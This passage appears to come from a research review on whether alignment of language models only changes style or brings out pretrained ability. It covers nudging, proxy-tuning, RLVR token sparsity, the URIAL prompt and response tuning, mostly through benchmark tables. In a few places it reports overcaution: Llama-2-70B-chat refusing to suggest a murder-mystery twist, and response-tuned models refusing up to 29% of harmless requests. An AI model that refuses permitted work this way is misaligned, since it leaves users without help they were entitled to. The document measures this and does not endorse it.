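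In their method, nudging, the base model writes until it is uncertain, meaning that the probability of its first choice falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. With 7B and 2B models as the small aligned models, nudging gave these percentages of correct answers on GSM8K.

| Model | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone | 10.0 | 6.7 |
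| Small aligned model alone | 25.5 | 63.8 |
| Large base model with nudging | 46.2 | 74.6 |
| Large aligned model | 48.5 | 85.4 |

In most of the tests, only about a tenth of the tokens came from the small model. In the Llama-2 case, the small model can't have supplied much of the mathematics, since it solves only a quarter of the problems by itself. Nudging therefore answers part of the objection about planning, because the base model chose most of the tokens and still did nearly as well as the large chat model.

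In one problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, the coach calls back 26, and the model must find how many don't make the cut. Llama-2-70B answered 21 without showing any steps. With nudges that included "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", it worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17. Most people would call those words style, but adding them corrected the answer. This supports the pretraining claim and counts against the idea that a change of style can't change accuracy.

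The size of the gain is less certain. Fei and colleagues took the last number in each reply as the model's answer to the mathematics problem, but base models often keep writing after they answer. In another of their examples, Llama-2-70B gives an answer and then starts to write out the question again. If numbers in this extra text caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the base model's 10% understates its ability, and some of the gain comes from learning when to stop.

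*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) proposes that so few words are enough because base models already contain narrow, predictable ways of continuing a text, and alignment nudges them into these with stylistic tokens such as "Sure". If so, KL divergence falls along an answer partly because the opening words steer the base model, and not only because the two models are similar.

Fei and colleagues leave open whether nudging works for instructions with several sub-tasks, and for models post-trained to improve at mathematics or code. The second question has become more important as developers have turned to RLVR.

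### Models trained to reason

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. Two copies learned by SFT from a larger model's solutions, one from solutions with long thinking and one from solutions without it. A third learned by RLVR. The table compares the SFT copy without long thinking and the RLVR copy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and gives their distance from the base model on MATH-500 (competition problems) and IFEval (instruction following that a program can check).

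| Measure | Base | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 score | 13.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| Average change in token rank | – | 10.6 | 0.98 |
| KL divergence, MATH-500 | – | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL divergence, IFEval | – | 0.283 | 0.019 |

The copy that improved far more had moved much less from the base model. This is strong evidence against using the size of a token shift to judge how much a model's abilities have changed. The SFT copy with long thinking improved to 52.0% on AIME, but both SFT copies got worse at following instructions. Their IFEval scores fell from the base model's 69% to about 42%, while the reinforcement learning copy scored 70%.

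Huan and colleagues also list the tokens that changed rank in individual answers. On a puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, 15 tokens changed rank for the reinforcement learning copy and 390 for an SFT copy. These counts are not adjusted for length, so they exaggerate the contrast if the SFT copy wrote longer answers. The SFT list contains many words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", and the same words appear when the request is to write a resignation email. Across many mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning copy mostly shifted words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "But" and "So".

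A small shift could still be incidental to the improvement. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse but Critical* by swapping tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it by RLVR. One was trained with SimpleRL, which limits how much the model can change, and the other with DAPO, which allows larger changes. At each position they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint of the two. On AIME 2024 it was close to zero for over 98% of tokens with SimpleRL and over 83% with DAPO. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions.

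They then let one model write and took a token from the other only where the two diverged strongly.

| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's accuracy | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Trained model's accuracy | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Trained model's tokens needed to lift the base model to about that level | 3.9% (38 per answer) | 7.8% (280) |
| Base model's tokens needed to bring the trained model down to about base level | 5.0% (29 per answer) | 10.1% (173) |

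So a small share of the tokens accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect. The tokens that ruined the trained models' answers mostly looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have found the two choices interchangeable. Someone reading a list of shifted tokens, as Lin and colleagues did, could therefore mistake an important change for a stylistic one.

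Lin and colleagues' threshold would miss most of these changes. Even where the two distributions diverged strongly, the DAPO model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Since fewer than 17% of tokens diverged noticeably, roughly 3% of all tokens would count as shifted. That share is smaller than Llama-2-7B-chat's, even though the DAPO model's accuracy on AIME had risen more than fivefold.

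The same result favours the pretraining claim, because RLVR was mostly choosing among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At strongly divergent positions, the base model had given the DAPO model's first choice a probability below 0.01 only about 5% of the time. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare promotions may still be important. A series of plausible tokens can also form a very improbable answer. If an answer depends on 280 choices and the base model makes each with a probability of 0.3, it will make all of them about once in 10¹⁴⁶ attempts. This overstates the difficulty, since many different texts can solve the same problem, but it shows that token rankings alone can't establish whether the base model could have found the solution.

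*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar replacement test that compares ways of choosing which tokens to replace. Selecting tokens by entropy, divergence, or the signed change in their log probability recovered the RLVR model's accuracy, but the signed change required the fewest replacements. The paper attributes the sparsity to the training method, which concentrates its updates on low-probability tokens.

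The case for elicitation looks weaker when a model learns from another model's reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), the researchers steered a base model towards particular reasoning behaviours at some of its tokens and measured how much of a reasoning model's advantage this recovered. Steering reproduced models trained by reinforcement learning well but could not fully reproduce distilled models, which learn by SFT on a stronger model's solutions. The denser shifts that Huan and Meng found after SFT also support this.

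### Adding a small model's tuning to a large base model

If alignment mainly teaches a manner of responding, what a small model learns from it should also work on a large one. The test is to measure how tuning changed the small model's probabilities and apply that change to a large base model:

$$\log p(y)=\log p_{\text{large base}}(y)+\log p_{\text{small tuned}}(y)-\log p_{\text{small base}}(y)+\text{constant}$$

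The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this method emulated fine-tuning and derive it from the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that Li and Liu also use. Inverting the formula gives a reward from a tuned model and its base model, even if the tuning involved no reinforcement learning. Mitchell and colleagues compute this reward from the small pair of models and apply it to the large base model one token at a time.

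They illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The numbers here are invented.

| Next token | Small base | Small tuned | Tuned ÷ base | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Boston" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "1955" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but not which city is correct. The large base model gives Paris a higher probability than Boston, but it gives the year of birth the highest probability. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratios makes "Paris", the correct answer, the most likely. Tuning doubled the probability of each city, so the knowledge of which one is right comes entirely from the large base model.

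Mitchell and colleagues tried this on three model families, using everyday requests and questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged the answers' helpfulness and factual accuracy. Combining a large base model with a small model's tuning produced nearly 70% of the gain in accuracy that comes from replacing the small aligned model with the large one. The reverse combination, a small base model with a large model's tuning, mainly improved helpfulness. This fits the hypothesis fairly well, since most of the gain in accuracy came with pretraining.

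The fit is imperfect, because if tuning taught only a style that is the same at every size, tuning a larger model should bring no extra helpfulness. GPT-4 was also an imperfect judge. It agreed with crowd workers only 61% of the time on whether a reply contained a factual error, although when the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77%.

Their experiments also compared two models known to differ in factual accuracy, a comparison missing from Lin and colleagues' percentages. The small tuned model and its combination with the large base model gave nearly the same probabilities for most tokens, even though the combination was more accurate. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the few large differences was in a digit of the calorie count. We should therefore expect two competent models to agree on most tokens, whether or not they know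 the same things.

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) evaluated the same arithmetic, which they call proxy-tuning, on standard tests. They steered Llama-2-70B with the difference between Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-7B.

| Test | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, open requests (win rate) | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| GSM8K | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
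| ToxiGen, toxic replies (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, informative and true replies | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Across these tests and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the base model and the chat model, but on GSM8K it closed only 53%. Nudging later closed 94% of the GSM8K gap using the same large base model and the same small chat model. Most of the GSM8K gap that proxy-tuning left was therefore probably due to how it combines the models' outputs, not to mathematical ability that the 70B base model lacked.

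On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, the proxy-tuned model was more truthful than the chat model (92.3% against 85.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights may damage some knowledge that proxy-tuning preserves. The proxy-tuned model may also have scored higher partly because it was more cautious. When the researchers applied the tuning difference more strongly, replies kept getting more truthful, but beyond a fairly low strength the replies became less informative, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often.

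On TruthfulQA, the tokens whose probability rose most included "Here", "Additionally", "While" and "common", which typically appeared in "is a common myth". Liu and colleagues count these as changes of style. But "is a common myth" rejects the false assumption in the question, so it helps determine whether the reply is true.

For GSM8K, Liu and colleagues compared the two sides of the equations in the model's working. Proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left of the equals sign and 0.056 on the right. In "16 − 3 = 13", the model has to decide what to calculate on the left side, and the right side follows from it. They conclude that tuning mainly affects "reasoning and style", which is broader than claiming it affects style alone. The result also strengthens the objection that a base model reading an aligned model's answer is given the plan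 and doesn't have to work it out.

The same arithmetic can also transfer facts, so successful transfer doesn't prove that the small model learned only a style. Liu and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B on news articles and used the resulting change in its predictions to steer GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about recent events. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, a small but statistically significant gain.

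Transfer worked less well when the small model had received a lot of further training on code. CodeLlama-7B solved 68.9% of a set of Python problems, given ten attempts at each. Llama-2-70B solved 70.7% when steered with CodeLlama-7B, while a 70B model trained directly on code solved 89.2%. Steering closed only about a third of the gap between the base and code-trained 70B models, whereas it closed nearly all of the corresponding gap on open requests. The large base model seems to have had most of what it needed to be a chat assistant, but not what further training on code would have taught it.

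Long reasoning transfers to some extent. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) applies the method to Qwen2.5-32B, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the guide. This raised the large model's single-attempt accuracy across four mathematics datasets by a relative 26% without changing its weights. With a guide that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the gain was 13%.

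## Turning a base model into an assistant with a prompt

Nudging and proxy-tuning still rely on an aligned model during generation. A stricter test uses only the base model, with instructions or examples placed in the prompt before the question. This is in-context learning, which changes the model's output without changing its weights. If this produces a good assistant, everything the assistant needs was in either the base model or the prompt.

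### The URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues followed their token comparison with a prompt called URIAL, which is 1,011 tokens long (about 670 words) and stays the same for every question. It begins by introducing a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. Next come rules adapted from Llama-2-chat's system prompt, such as being honest and declining harmful requests. Three sample questions with answers follow:

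- how to torture a friend who stole the user's money
- how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights
- what the common types of renewable energy are

The user's question comes last, in the same layout as the three conversations before it. The base model continues the document, and given that pattern, the most natural continuation is an answer to the question.

Lin and colleagues wrote the sample answers in the style of ChatGPT. Each one opens by engaging with the question. The detective and energy answers then list numbered points, each with a topic and details, and close with a short summary and an offer of more help. In the answer about the friend, the assistant declines the request, sympathises, and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft. Few test questions are about detectives or solar panels, so the facts in a reply have to come from the base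 model.

### Scores close to those of aligned models

The test had 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 graded the replies to 800 ordinary requests on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5. ChatGPT graded the replies to 200 harmful requests on safety. The table shows the average of the six grades.

| Base model | Question only | With URIAL | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
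| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the URIAL prompt, two of the three base models scored slightly higher than their developers' aligned versions. Llama-2-7B scored lower than its chat version, almost entirely because of safety. Its other five grades averaged 4.34 with URIAL, against 4.36 for the chat version. A prompt with eight examples raised its safety grade from 4.29 to 4.97, though its other grades fell a little. When people compared 100 pairs of replies, they judged more than 70% of the pairs to be ties. In the rest, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the aligned model.

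The style of the examples made a large difference. Llama-2-7B averaged 3.18 with plainly written examples and 3.72 with the examples most similar to each question, retrieved from a pool of 800,000. URIAL's three fixed examples scored higher than both, although more than half of their lead over the retrieved examples came from safety. They also scored higher than the plain examples on factual accuracy (4.16 against 3.56), even though the prompt contained almost no relevant facts. The longer, better organised replies may have been more accurate, or GPT-4 may have graded them higher because of how they looked.

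The grading also suited URIAL, whose rules ask for well-structured, detailed and engaging answers. Three of the six grades measure roughly those qualities. The aligned models used their developers' recommended system prompts, which can make a model too cautious. Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while the base model with URIAL suggested ten.

In another case, Mistral-7B-Instruct said that Facebook's parent company had not changed its name, while the base model, prompted with URIAL, correctly answered that the company had become Meta. Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can make a model forget what it learned in pretraining. This example fits that explanation, but one question can't establish it.

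Lin and colleagues write that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning instead of URIAL. This is a big exception, because a well-presented wrong answer is easiest to catch on these tasks.

### A harder test with follow-up questions

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models, including GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI gave the researchers access to. The test was MT-Bench, which has 80 difficult questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades the replies from 1 to 10.

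| Base model | Average, URIAL | Average, aligned | First turn, URIAL | First turn, aligned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the aligned version on the first turn with Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, the two models that had performed very well in the original study. With the other seven base models, the aligned version won both turns. So the original result was real, but it depended on which models Lin and colleagues chose and on testing mostly single questions.

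Follow-up questions account for most of the gap. GPT-4-Base was one point behind on the first turn and four points behind on the second. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this was because URIAL's examples all end after one answer, so they extended each example to two turns. With Llama-3.1-8B, the second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and adding three more two-turn examples under a separate label raised it to 6.71. The aligned version scored 7.73. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, the score rose from 5.55 to 6.31, while the aligned version scored 7.21. A better prompt closed about half of the second-turn gap, much as training on 30 dialogues had improved most of LIMA's conversations.

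The exception for coding and mathematics holds only for some models. With Llama-3-70B, the aligned version led by about 3.5 points each in coding, mathematics and extracting information from a text, and by one to two points in each of the other five categories. With GPT-4, the lead was smallest in mathematics (0.8 points) and largest in the humanities (4.0). These figures are rough because each category has only a few questions.

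### Which parts of the prompt matter

Some of URIAL's success comes from how tokens were chosen from the model's output, not from the prompt. By default, MT-Bench varies the temperature, or randomness, of this choice with the topic of the question. Lin and colleagues instead used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, with a repetition penalty that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. With these settings and no examples, the Mistral-7B-v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL.

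The base model's score depended heavily on the sampling temperature, while the aligned version did about equally well at every setting. This suggests that the base model often ranks a good continuation first but leaves a lot of probability on bad ones, which random sampling can pick, and that fine-tuning helps partly by making good answers more dependable.

Decoding settings can't replace examples, though. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares a model's replies to 805 requests with GPT-4-Turbo's. Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of these comparisons with no examples, 12.0% with one and 14.9% with ten. A single example made a large difference here, so the narrow gap on MT-Bench probably understates how much examples help.

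URIAL's written rules had no clear effect on the scores, so the prompt's effect must come from the sample answers. To find out what the model takes from them, Zhao and colleagues rearranged the three examples and measured first-turn scores again.

| Content of the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
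| Questions with the right answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Answers alone helped almost as much as complete examples. It seems the prompt mainly had to show what an assistant's answers look like, and the model could already produce answers that addressed the question. This is close to what Zhou and colleagues meant by selecting a subdistribution of formats.

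Prompts whose examples paired questions with mismatched answers did worse than prompts with no examples, especially when the answers' style was also wrong for the question. A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, and here the pattern was questions followed by irrelevant replies.

Matching answers to questions also mattered more with more examples. With six, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 when each question had its own answer, 6.98 when the questions were missing and 2.13 when each answer was moved to the next question. The first score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the three added examples for their effect on MT-Bench scores. Still, the model was using the relation between question and answer as well as the style.

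### The same examples in a prompt and in training

Zhao and colleagues tested whether using more than three examples helps further, since recent models can process prompts containing hundreds. They drew examples at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests and answers written by GPT-4-Turbo, and put up to 50 in Mistral-7B-v0.2's prompt and up to 250 in Llama-3.1-8B's. First-turn scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples. Second-turn scores kept falling as they added more single-turn examples, and ended up lower than the base model's scores with no examples.

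Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding many of them. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL and kept the best. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more examples raised it to 7.81, not far below the aligned version's 8.27. On AlpacaEval, which the researchers had not used to select examples, the fourth example raised Llama's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%. Some of the gain was therefore specific to MT-Bench.

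Comparing a prompt with a company's aligned model is a little unfair, since the company had far more data, so Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the two base models on 3 to 4,000 examples from SkillMix. On the first turn, Mistral-7B-v0.2 did equally well with prompting and fine-tuning up to about 50 examples, and better with fine-tuning beyond that. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt.

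This is some evidence against the few-examples claim, since the results of fine-tuning were still improving beyond a thousand examples. But the number of passes through the data also rose, from six for the smaller sets to fifteen for sets of 1,000 or more, so longer training may explain part of the improvement. Moon and colleagues had found that fifteen passes work much better than three.

On the second turn, fine-tuning clearly outperformed prompting, and the fine-tuned Mistral model did nearly as well as the official aligned version. None of its training examples contained a follow-up question, so, as with LIMA, the model most likely learned how a conversation continues during pretraining. Putting the same examples in a prompt had the opposite effect, perhaps because the model copied their pattern. Zhao and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the style of the examples.

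Prompting and fine-tuning can lead to similar grades, but they change the model's predictions differently. The researchers measured the KL divergence from the Mistral base model along 25 SkillMix answers. With URIAL, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and then dropped to almost zero. After fine-tuning, it stayed higher throughout, even when the model had trained on only three examples, and it was highest with 4,000. The model trained on all 4,000 had seen these 25 answers fifteen times, so some of its divergence may be memorisation, but this can't explain the result for three examples.

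### Reproducing an aligned model's own answers

Models can also get similar grades while giving different answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether a prompted base model can give the answers its aligned version would have given. They compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-Instruct, on 434 questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests from the LIMA data.

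They first looked at how alignment affects the variety of a model's answers. Base models give more varied answers when sampled repeatedly, and on disputed questions each answer usually takes one side. The chat model's answers resemble one another, but each tends to present both sides and to include points that the base model makes only across several attempts. The title refers to this shift from diversity across many samples to diversity within one answer. Most of what the chat model left out was unhelpful. Alignment therefore changed the content of a typical answer as well as its tone, but most of that content already appeared across the base model's answers.

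To measure how close two answers are, Lake and colleagues reduced each to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out very common words, and divided the number of shared stems by the total number in either answer:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two answers have 60 stems each and share 30, they have 90 different stems between them, and their similarity is 30/90, or 0.33. Two answers from Llama-2-7B-chat to the same question are about this similar, averaging 0.34 on the LIMA requests and 0.36 on the disputed questions. Lake and colleagues sampled five answers from the base model and kept the one closest to the chat model's answer.

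| Prompt for the Llama-2-7B base model | Similarity to the chat model's answer, disputed questions |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0.11 |
| URIAL | 0.24 |
| URIAL's questions with the chat model's answers | 0.26 |
| Similar questions with the chat model's answers | 0.27 |
| Chat model's answers, plus a summary of its answer to this question | 0.31 |

With the summary, similarity on the LIMA requests reached 0.33, almost as high as the chat model's similarity to itself. Lake and colleagues conclude that aligned behaviour is recoverable from base models without fine-tuning. But GPT-4 had written the summary from the answer the base model was meant to reproduce, so the prompt supplied much of the content. Without the summary, similarity reached only 0.27. Keeping the best of five samples also helps the base model, whose average on the disputed questions was 0.25 even with the summary.

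The factual accuracy grades are better evidence for Lake and colleagues' conclusion. On the LIMA requests, GPT-4 gave the base model 3.43 with no examples, 4.56 with URIAL and 4.71 when the chat model had written the sample answers. The chat model got 4.62. None of these prompts contained a summary. On the disputed questions, the base model got 4.02 without a summary and 4.09 with one, compared with 4.26 for the chat model. However, GPT-4's grades may have been influenced by style, and Lake and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

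### Newer, smaller and multilingual models

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, repeated Lin and colleagues' test on four newer base models. Each score below is the average of the five grades other than safety.

| Base model | Question only | With URIAL | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
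| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

URIAL nearly matched the aligned version of EuroLLM 9B but fell well short of the aligned versions of both Llama models. Ponce and Etchegoyhen point out that the Llama models had also been trained on preferences between replies, while the EuroLLM models had not. If this is the reason, a prompt can replace supervised fine-tuning better than it can replace later training stages. The model families also differ in pretraining and in the amount of fine-tuning, so this is only a likely explanation.

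The prompt was less effective in languages other than English. The two larger aligned models averaged 4.45 across English, French and Spanish, the same as in English alone, while URIAL's score fell from 4.06 to 3.98. URIAL's safety grade with Llama 3.1 8B fell by 1.24 points in Spanish. French and Spanish each make up only about 6% of EuroLLM 9B's pretraining data, against 50% for English, so a prompt may work best in the languages most common in the base model's pretraining data.

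Work from 2026 uses prompts mainly to make base models testable. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish when a question arrives in the chat format, because models learn that format's special markers only in post-training. Given a plain instruction to answer the question instead, it writes ordinary text.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a base model was shown one worked example and then asked to list 20 outcomes in given proportions. Its error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.10 on three of five tasks and below 0.20 on the other two. The instruction-tuned version was somewhat more accurate, with an error of at most 0.10 on all five. A formula computed the error, so an attractive style could not improve the score. The skill is narrow, but the base model already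 had most of it.

These are small models. The most capable base model in any of these comparisons is GPT-4-Base, from 2023, so the comparisons can't show how well a prompt would turn one of the best base models of 2026 into an assistant.

### What a prompt's success and shortfall show

Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can consistently bring out a capacity, it is reasonable to say the model has it. This is a good rule when the prompt contains no help with the answer, as in the Facebook case, but not when the prompt summarizes the answer. URIAL's prompt contains little help with the answers, so the method's success is fairly strong evidence for the pretraining claim, at least for general questions.

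Its success is much weaker evidence for the style claim. It shows that people can get an assistant's style, and much of its apparent helpfulness, without any training, but training could still change more than style. A prompted model and an aligned one could have the same average grade even if alignment had improved the model's mathematics and damaged its memory for facts. The KL measurements also suggest that fine-tuning does something that URIAL doesn't, but they don't distinguish differences in style from differences in substance.

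A prompt's failure is even harder to interpret. With URIAL, GPT-4-Base scored 5.93 on MT-Bench's humanities questions and Llama-2-7B scored 8.08. Llama-2-7B scored higher because the prompt suited it better, not because it knows more about the humanities. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the best examples for one base model sometimes lowered the score of another.

A prompt can also make a model perform worse. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 handles follow-up questions well, but when Zhao and colleagues gave it the URIAL prompt, its second-turn score fell from 7.18 to 6.48. The weights were the same, so the prompt can't have removed any knowledge. URIAL itself therefore probably causes at least some of the base models' weakness on second turns.

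Llama-3-70B's deficit of about 3.5 points in coding and mathematics is the one most likely to reflect something that post-training taught. But it could also come from a poorly suited prompt, or from an ability that the base model has but uses unreliably. One greedy answer per question isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need to sample the base model many times on each question and check whether any answer is right.

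## Instruction following from training that was not meant to teach it

The URIAL prompt and the LIMA examples both show a base model a range of requests with good answers. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave base models much less guidance. They trained Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on answers without requests and, separately, on single narrow tasks such as writing poems. They also tried three hand-written rules in place of training. Most of these changes made the models answer general requests, though less well than ordinary fine-tuning did.

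### Training on answers alone

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which this literature often calls instruction tuning, raises the probability of each response y given its instruction x. Response tuning replaces the instruction with an empty string. For k examples, the two methods minimise these losses:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}_{\text{instruction tuning}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid \text{empty string})}_{\text{response tuning}}$$

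The loss on the right can teach a model what good responses look like, but it can't teach the model that a request for a tiramisu recipe should be answered with one.

Hewitt and colleagues trained models on the LIMA dataset using either response tuning or instruction tuning. A language model then compared their answers on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, while the base model won 2.4% against that same version. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

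The model could still have learned about the requests from two indirect clues, but neither explains much of the effect. First, about a tenth of the LIMA responses begin by restating the question. After Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite those openings, response-tuned OLMo-7B still won 43.3% of comparisons. Second, the chat layout labels the speakers as user and assistant. With the meaningless labels A and B instead, response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 41.8%.

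Training on instruction-response pairs does help models follow the details of a request. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a similar study on newer base models and used a test that splits each request into separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of the requirements after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning. One request was for exam questions followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

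Pairing responses with requests in the training data can matter more for refusals. An and colleagues added 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses. Mistral-7B, trained on Alpaca responses and these refusals, refused 49% of unsafe requests when trained without the requests and 89% when trained with them. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on LIMA responses and the refusals, refused more unsafe requests without the pairs (85% against 77%), but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones (29% against 13%). Response tuning taught both models to refuse, but it was less effective than training on pairs at teaching them which requests to refuse.

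### Ranking good answers without producing them

If response tuning never connects requests with responses, the base model must already do so. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by pairing an instruction x with its own response y and with a response y′ to some other instruction. A model passes if

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)>p_\theta(y'\mid x)$$

Guessing would pass the test half the time. On pairs from the Alpaca data, base Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. OLMo-7B passed 74.5% of the time before tuning and 74.3% after. Instruction tuning therefore did not improve this ability in either model.

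A base model can rank two answers correctly and still produce neither, because it gives most of its probability to text that isn't an answer. In the invented example below, someone asks for a tiramisu recipe, and response tuning makes every assistant-like answer 10,000 times more likely relative to other text, whether or not it fits the request.

| Continuation | Base model | Multiplied by | After rescaling |
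|---|---|---|---|
| More requests for recipes | 0.99899 | 1 | 0.09 |
| A tiramisu recipe | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.90 |
| Advice about car insurance | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The base model is 100 times as likely to write the recipe as the insurance advice, but it would write the recipe only once in a thousand attempts. After tuning, it writes the recipe nine times in ten. The recipe is still 100 times as likely as the insurance advice, so tuning has taught the model nothing about which answer fits.

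The 80% pass rate probably understates the model's ability to recognize a relevant answer. The test compares the probabilities of two whole responses, and every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a short irrelevant response can score higher than a long relevant one. Without this bias, the pass rate might be easier to reconcile with the success of response tuning. As it stands, 80% looks too low to explain that success, because a model has to find a relevant answer among far more than two candidates.

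### Training on one narrow task

These results suggest that a base model only has to learn what a good response looks like. Hewitt and colleagues tested that idea by training on responses that would be bad answers to most requests. They made five single-task datasets of 374 to 1,000 examples each. The poetry set pairs "Write a poem called" and a title with the poem. The chess set pairs two players' ratings with the moves of a game. The table gives win rates against the model they instruction-tuned on LIMA.

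| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Mathematics problems from GSM8K | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on four of the five datasets made both models much better at answering general requests. When asked how the US states got their names, the models trained on these four wrote about state names instead of writing poems or programs. Some of what they wrote was false. One answer traced Georgia's name to "the King of Georgia", though another correctly traced it to King George II.

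The style of the training data carried over only partly. The mathematics-trained model used the GSM8K style for questions that resembled GSM8K problems. For most other requests it wrote ordinary answers, but ended them with four hash signs and a whole number, as GSM8K solutions do. This counts against the idea that alignment works by showing the model which format to use, because the narrow training data did not show these models the format of a general answer, yet they often used it once they had learned to respond at all. Training on suitable responses still helps. On Llama-2-7B, response tuning on LIMA gave roughly twice the win rate of training on the best narrow task.

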